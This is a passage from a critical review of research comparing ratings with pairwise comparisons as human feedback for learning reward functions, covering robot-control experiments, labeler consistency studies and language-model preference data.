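White and colleagues tested their loss for rating classes on two robot tasks, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped. The simulated labeler supplied 1,000 labels for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped, and they ran each setting ten times. For both ratings and comparisons, they requested labels for the clips or pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. To define the classes, they divided the largest possible range of returns for a clip into equal parts.

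On Walker, results improved with more rating classes, and ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. On Quadruped, ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons, but results worsened as classes were added.

The Walker result makes sense given how the labeler worked. With two equal classes, a clip counts as good only if it earns more than half of the maximum, so every label is the same until the agent produces such a clip. With six, a clip needs only a sixth of the maximum to leave the lowest class, so the ratings start to distinguish clips much earlier.

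The decline on Quadruped is harder to explain. White and colleagues suspect the placement of the class boundaries, but six equal classes include the boundaries of both two and three equal classes. Merging neighboring classes therefore turns six-class ratings into exactly the ratings a two-class or three-class labeler would have given, so the extra classes can't have removed any information. Human inconsistency, which they blame for poor results with eight classes, can't be the cause either, because the labeler here is a program. Unless the decline was chance, the cause is probably how the method learns from many classes, some of which may contain very few clips.

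Kharyal and colleagues found something similar on Reacher, in which a robot arm has to move its tip to a target and stay there. The number of rating classes strongly affected the results of White and colleagues' method but barely affected those of R4, Kharyal and colleagues' own method. So the best number of classes depends partly on the learning algorithm, and a bad result with many classes doesn't prove that people can't use them.

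### R4 against methods that use comparisons

The same paper has the largest direct test of the two formats with simulated labels. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with White and colleagues' method and with three methods that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses the agent's old experience by recomputing its rewards whenever the reward model changes. SURF (2022) also trains on unlabeled pairs, using the reward model's predictions as labels. QPA (2024) draws its queries mainly from the agent's most recent behavior. The table shows the average final return over five runs, on tasks where the maximum is 1,000.

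| Task | R4 (ratings) | White and colleagues (ratings) | PEBBLE (comparisons) | SURF (comparisons) | QPA (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

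Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four competing methods on three of the six tasks and reached a higher final return on four tasks. The count for final return matches their tables, but the count for speed doesn't. They measured speed by the area under the learning curve and required a p-value below 0.0125 because they compared R4 with four methods on each task. R4 meets that threshold against all four only on Humanoid-stand. On Walker-walk, for example, the p-value against QPA is 0.65.

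The published p-values for final return also look too low. They fit a calculation with 50 values per method, although each method had only five runs, so the researchers seem to have counted ten episodes from each run as independent evidence. Episodes from the same run share a reward model and a trained agent, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If almost all of the variation is between runs, only Humanoid-stand would pass the significance threshold for final return as well. R4's averages are still impressive, but five runs can't support most of the claims of statistical significance.

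Even taken at face value, the table doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons. White and colleagues' method also learns from ratings, and it does worse than the best comparison method on four tasks and better on two. On Walker-walk, the two rating methods differ by 660 points, more than R4 differs from any comparison method. How an algorithm uses its labels evidently matters a great deal, perhaps more than their format.

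In a separate experiment, Kharyal and colleagues trained both R4 and the method from White and colleagues on the same fixed sets of simulated ratings, with the same number of runs from each class, so the two methods differed mainly in their loss function. R4 learned faster on two of the three tasks and reached a higher final return on the third, Reacher (p = 0.04).

#### Are the budgets equal?

Every method in the six-task experiment received the same number of labels. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a comparison shows two clips, so a person would have to watch twice as many clips to supply the comparisons. At the speeds White and colleagues recorded, 1,000 ratings take 71 minutes and 1,000 comparisons take 115, about 60% longer. If people always worked at those speeds, R4's lead would be larger with equal human time for each method than with equal numbers of labels.

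However, the simulated ratings were much finer than people could give. On Walker-walk, the labeler sorted the first 40 clips into 16 possible ranges of return, and later clips into 10. Half of the 16 ranges lay below 100, in the bottom tenth of the scale, so returns of 15 and 25 got different ratings. A rating with 16 equally common classes carries 4 bits of information, far more than the about 2.3 bits that people manage when they identify the pitch of tones.

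The ranges also differed by task, and choosing them required knowing the returns. On Walker-stand, five of the initial ranges lay between 100 and 170 (including four only 10 points wide), perhaps because many early attempts score in that region. A researcher with access to the true reward can put the boundaries where they separate the most clips, but a person rating an unfamiliar robot doesn't know where that is. The extra precision favors ratings, and nobody has shown whether it outweighs the extra time that comparisons would need.

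#### Which clips get a label, and when

R4 also chose its clips differently from the other methods. It kept the 50 most recent runs, sorted them by predicted return, and took a third of its clips from the top 30% and the rest from the other 70%. It cut a 50-step clip from each chosen run, either at random or where the predicted return was highest. All the other methods except QPA chose the clips on which their predictions were least certain. R4 also collected more labels early in training, while the other methods spread theirs evenly.

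When Kharyal and colleagues removed both techniques, R4 did about as well on two of three tasks, so most of its performance there came from something else. On the third task, it needed at least one of them. They also gave the rival methods R4's labeling schedule, and the results stayed similar or got worse. But the rivals kept their own ways of choosing clips in that test. Nobody has yet shown how they would do with R4's way, so on some tasks part of R4's lead could come from choosing better clips to label.

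### Ratings among six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues collected the clips in advance, so they did not have to choose clips during training. They trained each reward model once and then trained an agent on it without further labels. Of the ten tasks, six required a simulated body to learn to move, one used a robot arm and three involved driving. The clips lasted up to 50 steps and came from agents at 20 stages of training, so they showed both poor and good behavior.

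The simulated labeler gave six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10, based on ten equally wide ranges of return
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections, in which an expert agent improves on a given clip
- descriptions, which give an average reward to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally worked best, although demonstrations did better on Swimmer. On every task, at least one other kind of feedback matched or beat comparisons between clips. Metz and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the presumed superiority of comparisons, but they don't say whether ratings or ordinary comparisons are better. Descriptions have an advantage because each one gives the reward model the value of a single step, so the model doesn't have to infer which part of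 a clip earned the label. A program can easily supply 10,000 such values, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people would be difficult.

The ratings did reasonably well even though Metz and colleagues fitted them by squared error, the loss that had failed with exact scores in 2017. This fits the earlier explanation about the size of rewards, because sorting returns into ratings from 1 to 10 puts every task on the same short scale, so a few very large rewards can't dominate the loss. It isn't a clean test, though, because the networks, the learning algorithms and the timing of the labels had also changed.

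With fewer labels, results got noticeably worse for ratings but held up relatively well for comparisons. Information content alone would suggest the opposite, since a rating on a ten-step scale can carry up to 3.3 bits and a comparison only one. Metz and colleagues warn that they set the rating boundaries using the full dataset and then drew a smaller sample from it, so the ratings weren't what a labeler with few clips would have produced. They also did only three runs per setting. Still, the result suggests that a learning algorithm may not extract all the information in a label.

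#### Accurate rewards and good agents

Reward functions fitted to ratings and to comparisons both correlated highly with the true reward on the six movement tasks, but this correlation was a poor predictor of how well the agents performed. On Ant, where the agent controls a four-legged body, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, yet the agents trained on them did badly. On Humanoid, the correlation was lower and the agents did almost as well as the expert.

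In the R4 experiments, Kharyal and colleagues measured how well the learned reward's ranking of runs agreed with the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. On Cheetah-run, R4 scored 0.60 and the three comparison methods scored between 0.81 and 0.88, yet R4's agent earned the most reward. The test used runs from training, where a reward model may rank most behavior correctly but misjudge the few actions that determine whether the agent improves. Measuring only how well a reward model reproduces the true reward therefore can't show which feedback format trains the better agent.

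#### Averaging the reward models

Metz and colleagues also combined the six reward models, either by averaging their normalized predictions or by giving more weight to predictions with lower estimated uncertainty. On the half-cheetah task, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse. Weighting by uncertainty didn't reliably fix this, perhaps because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

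An earlier trial with five kinds of feedback had been more encouraging, though it used only the half-cheetah and labeled single steps. Every pair of reward models that didn't include corrections performed better than either model alone. This includes the pair trained on ratings and comparisons, so the two formats can apparently complement each other. Because both kinds of label came from the same true reward, the gain probably came from averaging out the errors of two separately trained models rather than from different information about the task.

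In the same trial, the choice of reward model affected how ratings performed relative to comparisons. When Metz and colleagues replaced single reward models with ensembles (several models whose predictions are averaged), agents trained on comparisons improved enough to match agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on ratings got worse. The main experiments used a type of ensemble for every kind of feedback, so they may have put ratings at a disadvantage.

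### Labels with mistakes

Real labelers make mistakes, so several researchers added errors to the simulated labels. Kharyal and colleagues moved some of the simulated ratings to a neighboring class in a task where the agent balances a double pendulum. R4 performed about as well with 80% of its ratings moved as White and colleagues' method did with 10% moved.

The errors in this test were of a kind that R4 handles well. A rating was as likely to move up as down, so the average rating of similar runs stayed about the same, except near the ends of the scale. R4's loss fits that average. Ratings also moved by only one class, which excluded the worst mistakes, such as calling an excellent run "bad". The test compared two rating methods, so it doesn't show how errors would have affected pairwise comparisons.

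Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, tried to make the loss itself more tolerant. Their simulated labeler scores whole runs from 0 to 10 in proportion to the true return. The method then converts the scores into comparisons, so 400 scores yield 79,800 pairs, and fits them with the Bradley–Terry model. Because a small difference in scores is more likely to be a mistake than a large one, the method treats it as less certain. If the scores of two runs differ by $\Delta$, the target probability for the better run is

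$$1 - \frac{1}{2(\Delta + 2)^2}$$

A difference of one point gives a target of 0.944, and a difference of ten points gives 0.997. The gaps in predicted return that best fit these two pairs, each taken alone, are 2.8 and 5.7. The method thus keeps some information about the size of the difference, which an ordinary conversion to comparisons would throw away.

The correction is milder than Liu and colleagues describe. With their chosen constant, the target never falls below 0.875, although they write that it approaches 0.5 when two scores are similar. If a labeler gives 6 to the better of two runs and 7 to the worse one, the reward model still trains on the wrong order with a target of 0.94. Christiano and colleagues softened every comparison by about as much when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. Converting scores to pairs also spreads each mistake, because one wrong score among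 400 appears in 399 pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two movement tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with three runs each, and also tested it with noisy scores on two of these tasks. They report near-optimal behavior with less feedback than comparison-based methods need, and they describe the method as insensitive to unreliable scores. However, fewer labels don't necessarily take less human time. Most of the scored trajectories lasted 300 steps, while PEBBLE, the rival method, compares short clips. If those clips last 50 steps, as in the experiments by White and colleagues, the labeler watches 100 steps per comparison, a third of the number watched for most scores.

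Of these researchers, only Metz and colleagues added comparable noise to both ratings and comparisons. As noise increased, the reward functions learned from either format moved noticeably further from the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. The agents often performed surprisingly well despite the less accurate rewards, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the reward model from fitting tiny differences between clips too closely.

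However, the noise that Metz and colleagues simulate doesn't affect the two formats as it would with human labelers. For comparisons, the program adds random errors to the clips' returns and picks the clip with the higher result. The simulated labeler in effect rates each clip separately and gains nothing from seeing them together, unlike the people in the crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues. Metz and colleagues wanted equal noise so that the formats would be comparable, but equal noise removes the main reason for preferring comparisons. They also note that real labelers press wrong keys and misunderstand clips even when the difference is obvious, but the simulated comparisons contain few such errors.

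### Where simulated labelers differ from people

None of this noise simulates scale drift. If a labeler's standards rise as the agent improves, a mediocre early run can get a higher rating than a better late one, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions would repeat the error. Labels with random errors are much easier to learn from because the errors cancel out over many labels.

R4's rating classes change during training, but this doesn't simulate a labeler whose standards rise. The program merges the narrow ranges at the bottom of the scale after the first 40 labels, and each remaining class still stands for a known range of true returns. Rising standards would be easy to simulate by raising the boundaries as the agent improves, without giving the learning algorithm the new boundaries. Metz and colleagues explored a labeler that judges a clip against what an expert agent would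 have achieved from the same starting point, which is closer to how people seem to judge. But the expert's standard doesn't rise with the learner's ability, and on the movement tasks the labels were almost the same as those based on return.

The boundaries between simulated classes also match the true return more closely than human ones could. White and colleagues and Metz and colleagues use classes of equal width, so the step from 3 to 4 represents the same increase in return as the step from 8 to 9. Metz and colleagues rely on this equal spacing when they use squared error. People may well space their ratings unequally, and the experiment can't show how much damage that would do.

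Simulation also makes comparisons easier, because simulated labelers don't struggle with pairs of nearly equal clips. Metz and colleagues drop a pair if the two returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of all returns. If the returns follow a normal curve, this removes only about 6% of random pairs. More importantly, without added noise, the simulated labeler ranks every remaining pair correctly, even when the returns differ by only 11% of a standard deviation. The simulated labelers of Christiano and colleagues and of White and colleagues also always pick the better clip, however small the difference. A person may study such a pair for a long time and still have to guess. These pairs become more common as an agent's behavior settles, unless the system deliberately mixes in older clips.

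Finally, a simulated labeler judges behavior by the same reward that the researchers later use to score the agent. People may care about something the written reward leaves out, and their feedback can train the agent better as a result. On Ant, Christiano and colleagues got significantly better results from human comparisons than from simulated ones, apparently because they had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the agent less.

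## Studies with people supervising learning agents

Kharyal and colleagues cite a survey of human testing from Muslimani and Taylor (2024), *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Of the 45 studies of learning from comparisons in the survey, 22 tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those, about nine studies, included people who weren't experts. Among the 18 that reported how many people took part, the typical study had about 20. The survey excludes work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers available only as preprints.

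Muslimani and Taylor also had 16 people compare clips in two tasks in which an agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In the harder of the two, their method worked about as well with human answers as with simulated ones. However, they chose tasks that take only 40 or 48 comparisons to learn, so this is weak evidence that simulated results carry over to harder tasks.

### Half an hour with each format

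White and colleagues had 20 people who had never worked with the tasks use both formats. Seven taught the cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer, a jointed body in a fluid, to move forward, and six taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order, with a ten-minute break between the two. The agent learned during the session and then kept training without new labels until it had taken four million steps.

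Using the same people for both formats keeps differences in skill from distorting the result, and the random order guards against the effects of practice and fatigue. But the rating scale had only two classes, so each answer in either format could carry at most one bit. The study therefore can't show what ratings gain from a longer scale.

At an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, half an hour yielded about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons.

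On Swimmer, agents did better on average with ratings than with comparisons. On Cheetah, the two formats gave similar results. With ratings, reward rose quickly early in training on both tasks. White and colleagues report no significance tests, and with seven people per task, only a nearly perfect result would have been statistically significant. Even if six of the seven had trained a better agent with ratings, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

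Ratings show their clearest advantage when White and colleagues look only at the best three participants on each task. They suspect that some participants didn't understand the task, and one rating session on Cheetah did end with a reward below −10, while all the others, in both formats, ended above zero and usually above 20. Leaving out one such person would be defensible, but they left out four of seven after seeing the results.

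Picking the best three afterwards also favors whichever format gives more variable results. Suppose both formats produce the same average reward, but the standard deviation is 20 with one and 10 with the other. If rewards follow a normal curve, the best three of seven will average about 8 points higher with the more variable format.

Ratings also did consistently better than comparisons when one of the authors served as an expert labeler on Cheetah and Swimmer. This adds little evidence, because the author did only one run per format on each task and knew which format the paper was proposing.

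There is no standard formula for scoring a backflip, so White and colleagues watched videos of the best Hopper agent from each format. Both agents could do a backflip, and the researchers thought the one trained on ratings came closer to what they had in mind. This was again a judgment by the method's inventors about the best of six runs.

On Cheetah, participants gave more than twice as many ratings as comparisons in the same time, yet the agents did about equally well on average. This also makes it unclear how much the extra speed helps. Either a comparison was about twice as useful as a rating for training the reward model, or the one failed session hid a real advantage for ratings.

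The design may also have favored ratings, because people gave all the labels in the first half hour, when White and colleagues expect ratings to work best. Comparisons would have a better chance in a study where people return to label the agent after it has improved.

### Which format people found easier

After each session, participants answered questions about how demanding the work was, how successful they had been, how hard they had worked, and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt. At the end, they compared the two formats directly. They found pairwise comparisons more demanding and difficult, felt more insecure and discouraged while giving them, and thought they had done the task better with ratings.

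But they liked the two formats equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. White and colleagues consider the question about liking less informative than the others because liking is very subjective, but feeling successful or discouraged is just as subjective. People may find a task easier without enjoying it more, which matters if they have to do it for hours.

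In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) asked people either to choose between two trajectories or to show on a slider how strongly they preferred one over the other. People found choosing slightly easier, but the slider greatly improved learning of the reward function.

### Why rating took less time

In the crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues, people who compared items finished sooner than those who scored them. White and colleagues found the opposite, probably because both the question and the material were different. Scoring in the crowd experiments required typing a precise number, such as the distance between two cities, and comparing did not require that estimate. A labeler choosing between "good" and "bad" doesn't have to make such an estimate either. The crowd workers also judged mostly pictures and short texts, whereas a clip takes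 time to watch and a comparison requires watching two.

At the average speeds, a rating took 4.3 seconds and a comparison 6.9. If a clip lasts 1.5 seconds and the labeler watches each clip once, one after the other, deciding takes roughly 2.8 seconds for a rating and 3.9 for a comparison. Of the extra 2.6 seconds for a comparison, the second clip would account for 1.5 and the harder decision for 1.1.

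On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Watching a second clip doubles only the viewing time, so participants must also have spent longer deciding or replayed the clips. White and colleagues attribute the gap to pairs of very similar clips. The gap was smaller on Swimmer and Hopper, and they think this is because the goals were more complicated, which made single clips harder to rate.

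With longer clips, labelers would spend most of their time watching, so a comparison would take nearly twice as long as a rating unless the labeler can follow both clips at once. With short clips, the difference in time depends on the people and the interface. Christiano and colleagues' labelers took three to five seconds per comparison, about as long as White and colleagues' participants took per rating. Muslimani and Taylor concentrated on comparisons because they thought these could take less time than scores.

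Faster answers also save little time if the labeler spends most of the session waiting. In Muslimani and Taylor's study, each person supervised two algorithms and made at most 48 comparisons for each. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, 96 would take about 11 minutes, but the sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The rest of the time went to instructions, practice and a survey, and presumably to waiting while the agents trained. Under those conditions, a format that provides more information per answer is more useful than one that is quicker to answer.

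### How many classes people can use

Two rating classes may have been a poor choice for the head-to-head study. In a separate test on Cheetah, White and colleagues tried two to eight classes, with three runs for each number, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. They argue that labelers can easily attach a meaning to each class when there are only a few, but have trouble with eight and so rate less consistently.

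The labeler in this test was again one of the authors, who gave all the ratings for 21 runs, so the result may not hold for beginners. The explanation is also uncertain, because extra classes sometimes hurt the method even with simulated ratings.

Longer scales need not slow people down much. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm. Half chose between "good" and "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. The first group took 29 minutes and 22 seconds on average, and the second took 34 seconds longer. If the same holds for clips of a cheetah, participants could have used five classes almost as quickly as two.

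In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight participants chose their own scales and rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both. Here Hopper only had to hop forward. Participants could replay a clip, skip it if they were unsure, and add a lower class if a clip was worse than any before it. They used a little over six classes on average, within the range that worked for White and colleagues. People evidently want more than two classes, though their choice doesn't show how well they can distinguish six.

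Participants used the rating classes very unevenly, and they often gave different ratings to runs with nearly the same return under the task's written reward. Some of those differences are probably mistakes, but others may reflect qualities that people care about and the written reward doesn't measure. For example, participants had read that slow, controlled movements on Reacher are better than fast, unstable ones.

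Kharyal and colleagues found that 50-step clips of Hopper were too short to judge properly, so they used clips of up to 200 steps.

#### What the ratings taught the agents

Participants rated 159 clips of Reacher and 115 of Hopper. For each person and task, Kharyal and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the rated clips for training. They learned reward functions from these ratings with R4 and, separately, with White and colleagues' method, then trained agents on those reward functions.

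| Task | Final return with R4 | Final return with White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Returns on Reacher are negative, so values closer to zero are better. R4's advantage is statistically significant on both tasks (p < 0.006). Since both methods learned from the same ratings, the difference must come from how each method used them, as in the simulated experiments.

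The Reacher agents were still not very good by the written reward. The clips that people rated had an average return of −13.3, and the worst had −45.0. R4's agents did worse than the average clip, and those trained with the other method did about as badly as the worst one. Human inconsistency is probably not the main cause of these low returns, because R4 reached only −19.9 in the earlier experiment with simulated ratings.

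#### Was rating hard work?

Kharyal and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, scored here from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Overall workload was 2.05. Participants rated mental demand and effort at 2.29 each and insecurity at 1.29, but rated their own success at a moderate 4.86. The researchers added the questionnaire partway through the study, so the first three of the eight participants did not complete it.

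The session took about an hour, and a workload score of 2.05 suggests that rating clips for that long is manageable. The study doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing, because nobody in it gave comparisons. Comparing the score with those from other studies wouldn't show this either, since workload also depends on the clips, the session length and the participants.

### How steady ratings are

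Yu and colleagues measured how often people repeat their own ratings, which the other studies didn't do. Each clip showed a single movement by a robot arm that had to reach and press a green button. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred. The workers weren't told this, and three robotics experts in a pilot study hadn't noticed it.

The table shows how often workers repeated their first answer. The last column shows how often two random answers would agree if people used all points of the scale equally often.

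| Scale and rule for agreement | Observed agreement | Agreement of random answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad", same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, at most 1 point apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, at most 2 points apart | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad ratings if scores within two points of each other count as matching. This rule is loose, since any answer from 3 to 7 counts as repeating a 5. The conclusion is still fair, because random answers would match less often under this rule than they would agree on "good" or "bad". People can't reliably use eleven separate levels, but their scores contain more information than a good-or-bad rating.

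More worryingly, people's averages moved between the two halves. Yu and colleagues counted a shift if a worker's average changed by more than 0.5 points on the longer scale, or if the share of "good" answers changed by more than 5 percentage points. By this measure, 41 of the 45 workers who gave scores shifted, as did 33 of the 45 who chose between "good" and "bad". Random slips would produce some of these shifts. If a worker changes 24 of 100 good-or-bad answers with no preferred direction, the share of "good" answers moves by more than 5 percentage points about 30% of the time. That would account for about 14 of the 45 workers, far fewer than the 33 who shifted.

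The workers rated the same clips both times, so the change is scale drift, and a better or worse robot can't explain it. Of the 90 workers, 48 became more generous and only 26 became stricter, the opposite of what we would expect if standards rose with experience. Perhaps people start out expecting too much of a robot and adjust once they know what it can do.

Among workers who gave scores on an eleven-point scale, 84% of pairs had significantly different patterns of answers, compared with 58% among those who chose between "good" and "bad". Everyone saw the same clips, so these differences come from the people. The higher percentage doesn't prove that a longer scale makes people disagree more, because the same difference in strictness is easier to detect statistically with eleven points than with two.

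#### Whether the longer scale trains a better agent

Yu and colleagues then trained a robot on each worker's answers with TAMER. They subtracted 5 from the raw scores so that low ones became negative. Training on these scores gave an average return 0.9 points lower than training on good-or-bad ratings. The difference is small, given that returns could range from −50 to 14, but it means the extra levels didn't help by themselves.

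Filtering the scores improved the result. For each worker, the filter keeps two groups of past scores, one for behavior the worker liked and one for behavior the worker disliked. A 6 can therefore count as praise from a strict worker and as criticism from a generous one. The filter puts each new score into whichever group makes the two groups differ more, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to their group. With this filter, scores led to a return 4.2 points higher than good-or-bad ratings did.

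The gain is statistically significant but probably overestimated, because Yu and colleagues developed and tested the filter on the same set of human answers and gave good-or-bad ratings no comparable treatment. The result is stronger evidence for adjusting to each person's scale than for this particular filter.

### Helping people compare consistently

People don't always give the same answer when they see a comparison twice, either. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 42 people compared videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Each person judged 105 pairs, ten of which came up a second time. People using an ordinary side-by-side interface gave the same answer both times for 79% of the repeated pairs. This is close to the 76% for good-or-bad ratings in the study by Yu and colleagues, but the clips and the people were too different to conclude that the formats are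 equally consistent.

Preliminary interviews with 12 other people had suggested why answers change. Some missed details, such as a light collision between the can and the table. Several got bored or tired, and one called the work "incredibly tedious." Others changed their criteria. One participant initially thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. After he saw a robot pick up a can it had knocked over, he gave collisions a different priority. Comparisons can therefore drift too, since his later ones followed a different standard from his earlier ones.

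Lyu and colleagues built an interface to deal with these problems. It marks key moments, such as collisions, and has charts showing how unusual a run is in features such as speed or path length. It starts with pairs from different groups of runs, so labelers see the range of behavior before making fine distinctions. After each repeated pair, a message encourages labelers who were consistent and reminds the others to rest if they are tired.

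With this interface, consistency rose from 79% to 89%, a statistically significant difference. Participants found it easier to form criteria and were less bored. Their mental load was about the same (3.00 out of 7, compared with 3.28). But labeling took them longer, at 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair compared with 12.

The extra time roughly cancels the gain in quality. If we assume that each answer is independently right with a fixed probability, and ignore ties, a consistency of 79% means that people are right about 88% of the time, and a consistency of 89% means that they are right about 94% of the time. An answer carries 0.47 bits in the first case and 0.68 in the second, or 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute. By this estimate, the better interface is mainly useful when there are few clips to label, or when the labeler has to wait for the agent anyway.

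It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment. People who receive messages about their consistency have a reason to remember and repeat their earlier answers. The two groups also judged different sets of pairs, because the new interface chose which ones to show. The interface highlighted some features too, which may lead everyone to judge by them and so make answers more consistent without better reflecting what people want.

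The two groups felt about equally confident in their answers, even though one was clearly less consistent. Labelers' sense of how well they did may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of their labels. This is a reason for caution about the questionnaire by White and colleagues, in which people thought they had done better with ratings.

Labelers can get similar help with ratings. Liu and colleagues tested their scoring method with a few people on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. Next to each new run, their interface shows four earlier runs with the labeler's scores: the two with the closest predicted returns and the two with the most similar arm movements. The labeler can also correct the old scores, for example if their standards have changed. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. However, the labeler is also comparing runs in this setup, and a careful one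 will spend more time watching than someone who rates a single clip.

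## Ratings and comparisons of language-model outputs

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each new token is an action, and the finished answer is a complete trajectory. A labeler judges each finished answer once. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore gave their model a single reward at the end of each summary.

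Two language-model answers are in some ways easier to compare than two clips. Both answers respond to the same prompt, whereas one clip may show a simulated cheetah running at full speed and the other a cheetah getting up. The labeler can also reread both answers. But a long answer takes much longer to read than a two-second clip takes to watch, and a labeler who doesn't check the facts can miss a mistake.

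### How often labelers agree

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained their labelers, discussed hard cases with them and dismissed the weakest. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Agreement depended heavily on the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the labeler. It was about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs and about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the pairs with each other reached about 95%, though some may have adopted a colleague's view.

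If each labeler is independently right with the same fixed probability, 72% agreement means that labelers are right about 83% of the time and that each comparison provides about 0.35 bits of information. The majority of three labelers should then agree with another equally accurate person 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 77% agreement when they compared such majorities with their own answers. They still usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

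They also checked for drift by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches. The share of labelers who preferred one source over the other stayed about the same.

Later projects report similar agreement. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3% of the time. Experts who compared long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed 71.4% of the time, and more often about law than about the arts.

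People also change their minds. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were choosing the answer they would like to receive, so a different choice isn't necessarily a mistake. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". These percentages fit 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" choices to test their models. Stiennon and colleagues had found that low-confidence comparisons were less useful for training, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

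In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two labelers rating answers from 1 to 5 gave the same score in 52.2% of cases and scores one point apart in another 30.7%. They agreed most on the worst answers and least on the best. Two people are less likely to match by chance when choosing among five scores than when comparing two answers, so the higher agreement on comparisons (73%, against 52% for ratings) doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable. A fair test would need to collect both ratings and comparisons of the same texts.

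### Two ways of judging the same translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared ratings with pairwise comparisons in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, using 800 machine translations from German to English. Sixteen university students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. The researchers repeated a quarter of the items to see whether people gave the same answer twice. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

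| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labelers | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, with each labeler's ratings standardized | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Agreement of labelers with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| How easy the task felt, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.69 |

Comparing outputs was slightly easier than rating them. People were also somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and they did not agree more with one another. One person can consistently prefer a clumsy but complete translation to a fluent one with an omission, while another consistently prefers the fluent one.

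Standardizing the ratings raised agreement because some students were stricter than others. Standardizing was fairly safe here because everyone judged the same translations. Differences in strictness can be large. Among the experts who judged aesthetic quality for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. These experts agreed more when they made comparisons, but they still differed in how often they chose a tie, from never to a quarter of their answers.

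Kreutzer and colleagues then dropped the labelers who were least consistent with themselves. Agreement rose to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later overview of this work, cites both figures against "blanket statements" in favor of comparisons. The figures are weak evidence for that argument because the researchers used a different cutoff for each format, keeping eight of the 16 people who rated but only five of the 14 who compared. When they instead dropped the most disputed translations, keeping at least 70% of the items, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for ratings (0.32).

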